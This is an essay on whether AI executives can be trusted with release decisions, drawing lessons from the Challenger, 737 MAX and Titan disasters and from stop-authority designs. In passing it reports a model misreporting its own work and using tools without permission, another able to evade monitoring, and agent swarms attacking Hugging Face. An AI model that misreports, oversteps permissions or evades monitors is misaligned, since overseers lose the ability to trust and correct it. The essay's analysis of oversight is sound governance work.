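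The available cases are also a biased sample, because companies have good reasons to publicise a delay for safety and to keep quiet about a rushed launch. OpenAI announced its August pauses itself, but the public learned about the GPT-4o tests from unhappy employees. Companies sometimes admit to haste after a visible failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It then acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that launching anyway because users liked it had been "the wrong call".

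A company's stated reason for a delay can also be incomplete. Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model (one that anyone can download) twice in the summer of 2025. In June he said researchers had made an unexpected discovery worth waiting for, and in July he said the company needed more safety tests because it could not take the model back after releasing it. OpenAI released the model in August. Both explanations may be true, but if Altman had given only the second, the whole delay would have looked like caution. Similarly, the pause before GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI time to repair research systems it needed for its own work, and GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that would have annoyed customers.

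### Does commercial pressure always win?

The claim is false if taken literally, because Anthropic held back a chatbot in 2022 when it could have been first to market, and OpenAI gave up a planned October launch in 2026. A defender could reply that both companies released something similar before long, and that commercial pressure determines how long a company holds back.

There is some evidence that companies now delay releases for less time than they used to. OpenAI took almost nine months to publish all of GPT-2, and Anthropic waited most of a year before it launched Claude. In 2026, Anthropic released a safer Mythos after about two months, GPT-6 Astra came out four weeks after OpenAI's first warning, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within seven weeks. By then, the stakes were far higher for the public and for the companies' revenue. However, safety teams have also become larger and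 faster since 2019, which may partly explain the shorter delays, and this comparison would miss a model that a company had quietly withheld for two years.

The kind of danger may affect release decisions as much as its size does. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work and used tools without permission, faults that paying customers would soon have noticed. GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade monitoring was arguably more worrying, but few customers would encounter it, and OpenAI released that model while it continued to investigate. This is only one pair of cases, and OpenAI also had reassuring results about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, but the difference is what one would expect from a company whose customers punish some failures much more than others.

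According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. They may be right, but the belief is also convenient because it shifts responsibility for continuing onto their rivals and governments.

A better test would be a finished model that customers want and rivals can match, but whose danger falls almost entirely on outsiders. The company would have to withhold it for many months and lose business as a result. None of the releases and delays of 2026 meets all these conditions. The unreleased models that worry employees at OpenAI and Anthropic could meet them if a competitor starts selling an equally capable model first.

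## Whether an executive who fears catastrophe can be trusted with the decision

If a company has to withhold a model for safety reasons and lose business to a rival, the person deciding may well be someone who has publicly warned that AI could kill large numbers of people. Final authority seems safer with such a person, because an executive who believes in the danger will weigh it, while a sceptic might treat the safety report as a formality. This argument works only if the belief is sincere, survives commercial pressure, and makes the executive more inclined to hold back.

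### What the chief executives have said

Sam Altman wrote in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he described the worst outcome as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*). OpenAI promised that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to "operate as if these risks are existential", though it thought that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable.

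On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

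Dario Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed outside evaluators inside every company, then coordination among democratic countries, then a global agreement, and committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately.

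*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel also published on 30 November, called for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems building better AI systems. But Amodei still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought it was possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

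Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. He incorporated xAI the same month. In 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. He responded publicly to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

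Demis Hassabis, like Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he called the chance of such a disaster "non-zero" but declined to give a figure. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported Amodei's September essay.

Mark Zuckerberg is the exception. In 2017 he called people who promoted doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". By July 2025 he had accepted that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". But in September 2026, while the other four were endorsing a slower pace, he suggested that the industry did not need to slow down.

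### Are the warnings sincere?

The warnings are unlikely to be only marketing, because they began so early. Altman published his in 2015. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, in 2016, when he worked at Google and had no company of his own to promote.

Recent statements are weaker evidence because, as with Mythos, they can double as advertising. The delays that accompany the warnings are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it delayed the start of training by six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company can check either date. In October, Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something,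 since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently did not see it as a serious cost.

Altman and Amodei probably believe that AI could be catastrophic. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, granted that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to give him less power. If sincerity were a qualification for the job, it would also become harder to judge, because anyone who wanted final authority would have a reason to sound worried.

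### Beliefs under pressure

Executives should change their minds when the evidence changes. According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI development was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue anyway. He changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face, which was a good reason to change it.

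Altman's views on regulation have moved back and forth. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year, and that same month Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, the Washington Post reported. In 2026 he proposed limits again. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that when the New Yorker asked him about his shifting commitments, Altman replied that some people want a leader who never changes their mind, but that AI changes extremely quickly. This is a fair defence of changing one's mind in general, but it doesn't explain why he opposed government approval in 2025, when models were much more capable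 than in 2023.

An executive can also keep believing in the danger while promising less. In January 2026 Amodei published his warning that real danger was closer, and the following month Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop. Anthropic had an argument for this, but fear of the danger was evidently not enough to make it keep the promise.

The promises that remain depend on executives predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. About 83% said they would, but only 43% did. The students predicted that 56% of their peers would buy one, which was much closer. Stopping work on a frontier model is a far weightier decision than buying a flower, but an executive would also have to give up far more, so there is no obvious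 reason to expect better predictions.

Amodei's promise to stop also depends on his concluding that AI cannot be built safely. He would have to conclude this while running a company whose value depends on the opposite being true. He did not name anyone else whose judgment could trigger the promise.

### When does fear favour a pause?

Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if their own company leads, 20% if a rival leads and 5% if all the companies slow down. (These figures are invented.) The executive would like everyone to slow down, but can only pause their own company. Pausing lowers the risk to 5% if the others follow, but raises it to 20% if they don't and a rival takes the lead.

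If *p* is the probability that rivals follow, the expected risk after a lone pause, in per cent, is 5*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 − 15*p*. This is below the 10% risk of continuing only if *p* is above two-thirds. An executive who thinks there is an even chance that rivals would follow should therefore keep going, even if terrified of catastrophe and indifferent to money, because pausing would raise the expected risk to 12.5%.

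The result depends heavily on how dangerous the executive thinks their own company's lead would be. The table keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Risk if the executive's own company leads | Chance of a general slowdown needed to justify a lone pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never justified |
| 10% | More than 67% |
| 15% | More than 33% |
| 20% | Any chance at all |

If the executive's own lead is actually as dangerous as a rival's, the company loses nothing in safety by giving it up, so any chance of a slowdown favours pausing. An executive who mistakenly puts that risk at 10% would demand two-to-one odds of a slowdown before pausing.

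The calculation assumes that a company loses its lead if nobody joins its pause, which is too pessimistic for a pause of a few weeks. If a short pause carried only a one-in-five chance of losing the lead, the risk after a failed pause would be 12%, and the executive would need only a 29% chance that the others would follow. But a short general slowdown also reduces risk less. If it lowered the risk only to 9% instead of 5%, the executive would again need a two-thirds chance that the others would follow. Executives may also see reasons other than profit to avoid delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and an executive who expects AI to cure many diseases will want those cures to come sooner.

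Altman matched Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators within days, so companies sometimes copy each other's precautions, at least easy ones. A general slowdown is much harder to arrange. President Trump rejected it, and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto. In November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after calling for a slower pace. An executive could reasonably put the chance that rivals would follow well below two-thirds, in which case the fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to keep going.

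A model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a similar trap. In one of its four outcomes, both competitors would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will exploit a pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard rushes to catch up, and this ends only when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful. So one executive's fear may have little effect unless their competitors share it.

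### The belief that one's own company is safer

The argument that someone worse will otherwise build advanced AI first has been part of this industry from the start. In a 2015 email later made public in litigation, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI development, and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Amodei makes a more developed version of the argument, claiming that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk by showing that careful practices are possible, because rivals then copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that other companies then become much more interested in those practices.

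This may well work for particular safeguards. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, which makes it hard to tell whether the net effect is good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If those practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they don't make up for the faster race. In terms of the earlier example, Anthropic might be a safer leader than a rival and still, by taking part, raise the risk whoever leads.

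There is strong evidence that people overrate themselves in comparisons like this. Ola Svenson (1981) asked students to compare their driving with that of others in their group, and 88% of the Americans rated themselves safer than the median driver. Ethan Zell and colleagues (2020) pooled studies covering more than 950,000 people and found a substantial tendency for people to rate themselves above average, with little sign that it was due to selective publication. This doesn't prove that a particular executive is wrong, because some company has to be the safest, but if all five chief executives believed it was theirs, at least four would be mistaken.

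Another problem would be moral licensing, the idea that people who have recently done something good feel freer to do something bad. An executive who has published a long warning about AI might feel entitled to take a risk with the next model. In a well-known experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), people who had written about themselves using flattering words then pledged less to charity. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate such results and found no effect (2014). Their later review of 91 studies found a modest average effect, but Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott concluded in 2019 that publication bias had inflated it. After correction, the effect was small by one method and indistinguishable from zero by another. Moral licensing is therefore too uncertain to be a serious argument against trusting worried executives, but their tendency to overrate their own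 companies is a good argument against it.

### Helen Toner's objection, and a reply

Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. In early November 2026, Nilay Patel asked her on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* whether Altman was trustworthy. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she answered that the world is in quite bad shape if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people with more perspectives.

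In September, Toner called OpenAI's delay of its latest model a good decision, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), so she doesn't claim that Altman always decides badly. She said all the leading companies want to act responsibly, but worried that they might not weigh risk as the public would when there is "a competitor breathing down their neck".

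David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants AI companies to have the kind of redundancy found in commercial aviation, according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). A tired aircraft mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other safeguards catch the error. Such redundancy protects against honest mistakes as much as bad motives. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman has also warned that AI could go very badly if power is concentrated in one person or company.

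One reply is that an indifferent executive would be worse, which is probably true, especially for releases. An executive who thinks the risk is zero has no safety reason to withhold any model. A worried one might hold back a dangerous product while training continues, since that gives up less of the company's lead than a full pause. A sceptic has one fewer motive for racing, because they don't fear what a rival might build, but they can still have plenty of commercial motives.

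However, this reply compares two people in the same job, while Toner objects to how much depends on the job. A company can appoint a chief executive who fears catastrophe and still require someone else's agreement. That second person would be most useful when a sincere executive has concluded that going ahead is less dangerous than holding back, because that conclusion depends on the executive's assessment of their own company, which they are badly placed to judge. OpenAI's framework also does not require a future chief executive, or a designee, to share Altman's fears.

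## Executives who overruled engineers: Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Titan submersible

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company settled an internal disagreement over a launch. They know much more about a few decisions in older industries, because official investigators questioned the participants and read their correspondence after people died. The best-known examples include the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the development of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and the dives of the Titan submersible. In each case, the organisation went ahead although someone with technical knowledge had raised a serious concern. OceanGate, which operated the Titan, was the only one whose chief executive personally overruled the objector.

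### The night before Challenger's launch

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from escaping. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. In a memo the previous summer, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he had warned that the company was in danger of losing a flight.

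That evening, Thiokol's engineers presented their data by teleconference to managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Gas had escaped past the main seals in two joints and blackened the grease behind them. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, therefore recommended not launching below 53°F.

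The NASA managers pointed out that gas had also escaped on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but when they asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

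Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs. The senior manager in the room, Jerry Mason, then said that a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that the main O-ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst previous flight and still seal, and that the second O-ring would hold if the first one didn't. The second argument was weak, because in December 1982 NASA had stopped classifying the joint as having a full backup. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. A booster joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

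Lund told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, the company had instead tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. The burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to wait. Because the evidence on 27 January seemed thin on both sides, that shift decided the outcome.

Stronger evidence was available, but both sides had compared only the flights with damaged seals. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights below 65°F and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

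The most senior official in the launch decision, Jesse Moore, was not told about the argument. Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, admitted that he had chosen not to report it to more senior officials. Around 11.30 that night, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the official directly below Moore, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that issue resolved at his own level. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

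### Normalization of deviance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managors had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the records for years, disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules and that nobody had simply overridden the engineers. Over several years, both engineers and managers had come to accept O-ring damage as normal. NASA's engineering culture also required people to support safety claims with numbers, and Boisjoly had none.

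Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises it as an organisation gradually coming to accept as normal what it once saw as an anomaly. Thiokol and NASA had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned away part of one, but nobody reported this at the top-level review for the next flight. As more damage appeared, both organisations raised the amount they considered acceptable. In July 1985, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches because of the problem, but Mulloy waived it for flight after flight.

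The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work, also thought the problems began before that evening. It agreed with much of the commission's account but blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people more than a failure of communication.

Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years before the launch. It explains less well why Lund dropped his own recommendation in half an hour, with little new data, after an important customer had attacked it. Boisjoly accepted that managers have the right to overrule engineers after hearing them, but felt that the managers were under great pressure to launch. Both explanations could be true. If Vaughan is right, though, more cautious managers might not have prevented the accident, because they would have inherited the same standard for acceptable damage.

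### What Boeing's senior managers knew about the 737 MAX

The fullest official account of the 737 MAX is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

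Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Airlines wanted their pilots to move over from older 737s without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically.

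Boeing employees noticed the danger of MCAS early. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four. In 2015, an engineer asked by email whether a single sensor failure could cause a problem. Boeing kept the design, reasoning that pilots would recognise a familiar emergency and switch off the motor that was moving the nose. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to AirInsight (2020), which summarised the committee's conclusions, Boeing either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or did not address them adequately.

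The managers who approved the design seem to have known little about these warnings. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, approved a change in 2016 that made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. He later told the committee's staff he had not known that the system relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a manager at the Boeing factory that assembled the 737 MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Production continued, and that December Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. But investigators attributed the crashes mainly to MCAS, so stopping the line might not have prevented them.

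By the time Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia, on 29 October 2018, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. Boeing's top executives could no longer say that they had not heard of the problem. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond, and airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed 132 days after the first one. The crashes killed 346 people, as the House Transportation Committee reported. (Shareholders later sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety.)

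In the 737 MAX case, the decision most like an executive's go/no-go decision was Boeing's choice to keep the aircraft in service after the first crash, when it knew about the fault. The years of design work included no single meeting like Thiokol's caucus.

### The Titan and its chief executive

OceanGate sold trips to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with an experimental carbon-fibre hull. Its co-founder and chief executive, Stockton Rush, worked with a university laboratory before taking the engineering in-house in 2016, according to The Maritime Executive's *Lost Submersible Titan Had a Long List of Failures Before Fatal Dive*.

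David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the Titan in January 2018. An inspection report from OceanGate (2018) records that the engineering director had refused to give him pressure-test results for the window. Lochridge also asked repeatedly for evidence that the hull was strong enough. According to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, chief executive Stockton Rush told him at a meeting the next day that "there has to be some confidence in senior management" and that not everybody at Boeing signs off on the aerodynamics. OceanGate then dismissed Lochridge.

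Rush had a point that a company cannot let every employee approve every component. But Lochridge was responsible for the safety of people on the dives, and he had asked to see test results, which is much less than asking for a veto.

Rush also avoided independent checks. Classification societies, outside bodies that compare designs with engineering standards, certify most commercial submersibles. OceanGate argued in 2019 that these societies took too long to assess new designs and that operators' mistakes caused most accidents anyway. In 2018, more than three dozen people in the industry had warned Rush that his approach could end in catastrophe.

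In July 2022, people heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from a dive. Strain readings from the hull changed afterwards, but OceanGate kept diving. The Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, and the four people with him. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the disaster was preventable and that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. By 2023, OceanGate had no outside oversight and no experienced staff on the expedition, which allowed Rush to ignore vital inspections and data. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also faulted the company's engineering process.

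Rush took the same risk as his passengers and died with them, which complicates the argument that executives take too much risk because other people will suffer the harm. OceanGate was short of money, and former employees testified that it put profits over safety, according to Michigan Public (2025), so incentives probably played some part. But Rush would hardly have boarded the Titan if he had expected it to implode. He seems to have been sincerely wrong about the danger, and he had removed the people who might have corrected him. AI executives could make the same mistake even if a catastrophe would harm them too.

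### The same failures in an AI company

OpenAI's framework officially puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch. The company followed this principle when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026, and its 30-minute rule for security alerts likewise puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. It is less reassuring that the company released GPT-6 Astra the next month, while questions about monitoring were still open.

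The burden of proof could also shift without a change in the written rules. At a launch review, for example, the product team might ask the safety staff to show that someone could really use the model to build a weapon. If they can't, perhaps because nobody has run a realistic test, others at the meeting may treat their silence as approval. The chief executive could prevent this by asking what evidence would justify the launch if no date had been set.

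Final authority is also of little use to a chief executive who doesn't hear the objections. Moore could have stopped the Challenger launch, but he hadn't heard the engineers' objections. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that they would not have launched if they had had the temperature data. William Lucas, the head of Marshall, knew that Thiokol had raised a concern, but not that nearly all its engineers opposed the launch. He said he would have objected if he had known. He had seen only Thiokol's final recommendation in writing.

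An AI company could easily repeat this by sending its chief executive a conclusion without the objections to it. Anthropic's practice of giving its board the internal criticism along with the Risk Report is a good precaution. It wouldn't have helped at OceanGate, though, where the chief executive heard the objection and fired the person who raised it. Only a person or body that the chief executive can't dismiss offers much protection against someone like Rush.

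Past success is another poor reason for confidence. Mulloy argued that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. If each launch had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle, a run of 24 launches would still succeed about 38% of the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

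The 24 flights also provided little evidence about launching on a freezing morning, because none of them had taken place in such cold. Similarly, a new frontier model is usually more capable than the ones a company has already released safely, but the company may be tempted to count those releases as evidence that the new model is safe. If the company also raises a danger threshold shortly after a model crosses it, or drops a test that its models keep failing, outsiders should suspect the kind of drift that Vaughan described. Some of these changes will be justified, since early thresholds were partly guesses, but the company should be able to explain what it has learned beyond the fact that nothing has gone wrong.

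### Where the comparison fails

AI developers have much less settled knowledge to rely on. Thiokol's engineers could name a temperature, and classification societies had standards against which they could have checked the Titan. No comparable standard specifies how often a model may fall for a trick before it is too dangerous to sell. An AI safety team's objection is therefore more likely to be mistaken than an objection based on a well-understood material. The executive's confidence is equally hard to justify, however, and when neither side can prove its case, it matters even more who has the burden of proof. (The difference is one of degree, since nobody understood carbon-fibre hulls very well either.)

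Challenger's crew and the Titan's passengers had agreed to go, even if nobody had told them everything about the danger. But people who die in an attack that an AI model made possible may never have heard of the model, and they cannot avoid the risk as airline passengers can by refusing to board an aircraft they know is unsafe. The case for outside consent is therefore stronger for AI than it was for the shuttle.

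An AI company has one advantage in that it can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, whereas nobody could call back Challenger after ignition or the Titan at a depth of more than 3,300 metres. This makes a mistaken release less serious if the company notices the harm early and is willing to act. The 737 MAX shows how much depends on that willingness. Regulators could have grounded the plane after the first crash, and airlines could have stopped flying it, but they waited until the second crash.

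### The decisions that nobody investigated

These cases are well documented because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often executives were right to overrule their engineers. Counting only disasters repeats the mistake NASA and Thiokol made when they compared only flights with damaged seals. A fair test would also include launches that went well despite an objection and launches cancelled for no good reason, but hardly anyone investigates those.

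In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage it, as had happened to Columbia in 2003. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. Discovery flew in July and came home safely. Its safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, any more than 24 successful flights before Challenger proved that the O-rings were safe, but he knew the objections when he decided, and he had a plan in case they were correct.

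How much weight an objection deserves depends partly on how bad a disaster would be compared with a delay, so even a complete count would not settle it. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, two of which would end in disaster. An executive who always overruled them would be right 98 times. Heeding every objection would cause 98 unnecessary delays and prevent two disasters, which would be better overall if a disaster were more than 49 times as bad as a delay. For an AI model that could kill thousands of people, a disaster could easily be worse than that.

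The calculation assumes that waiting solves the problem, which is more plausible for a rocket than for an AI model. In their first call with NASA on 27 January, Thiokol's staff suggested delaying Challenger's launch only until noon or the afternoon. An AI company that holds back a deceptive model may not know how long the fix will take.

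## Authority to stop compared with authority to proceed

If a mistaken release would be far worse than an unnecessary delay, a company can make models easier to stop than to release. Under this asymmetric authority, many people may halt a model, but releasing it requires agreement from a few senior people or from every member of a group. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from other industries. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll each station, and one "no-go" holds the launch. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it.

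### Four kinds of stop power

Suppose that on a Friday evening an engineer at an AI company notices that a model in training is trying to guess passwords.

If the engineer has a **veto**, the run stops until the engineer agrees to restart it. A **temporary hold** stops the run for a fixed time, say 24 hours, unless someone more senior extends it. Under a **duty to escalate**, the engineer must tell a superior, but training continues in the meantime. With a **stop that only a higher body can lift**, the engineer halts the run, and neither the engineer nor the chief executive can restart it until, for example, the board has voted.

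The differences matter most when other people are slow to respond. If nobody senior reads the engineer's message until Monday, the run stays stopped all weekend under a veto or a stop that only the board can lift. It restarts on Saturday evening under a temporary hold, and it never stops under a duty to escalate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have duties to escalate. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should coordinate an immediate reaction with leadership. Anthropic must promptly notify its board when it confirms a violation of its policy that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is closer to a temporary hold, since staff are expected to pause the activity themselves, but leadership could presumably restart it at any time.

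### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz argued that an organisation's structure affects which mistakes it makes, because it determines how its members' errors combine. They compared two extremes, a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, and a polyarchy, in which it goes ahead as soon as anyone approves it. An author who sends a manuscript to ten publishers faces a polyarchy, because one acceptance is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

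*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, in which a project needs at least *k* approvals from *n* members. If each member independently approves with probability *p*, the chance that the project goes ahead is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) over all *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. The chance is *p*^*n* if everyone must approve and 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* if one approval is enough.

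### Three reviewers

Suppose three independent reviewers examine every model. Each approves a dangerous model 20% of the time and rejects a safe one 10% of the time. (These figures are invented.) So *p*, the chance that a reviewer approves a model, is 0.2 for a dangerous model and 0.9 for a safe one.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 20% | 10% |
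| Any one of three may approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |

The reviewers are equally competent in every row, but the company releases about 60 times as many dangerous models when one approval is enough as when all three reviewers must approve. With a two-thirds majority, it releases fewer dangerous models and holds back fewer safe ones than with a single reviewer. Requiring all three to approve is a harder choice, because it cuts dangerous releases much further but holds back more than a quarter of the safe models.

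Whether a third approval is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 models in every 1,000 are dangerous. Requiring a third approval then stops about one more dangerous model and holds back about 241 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is, on average, more than about 250 times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, it must be more than about 2,500 times as bad.

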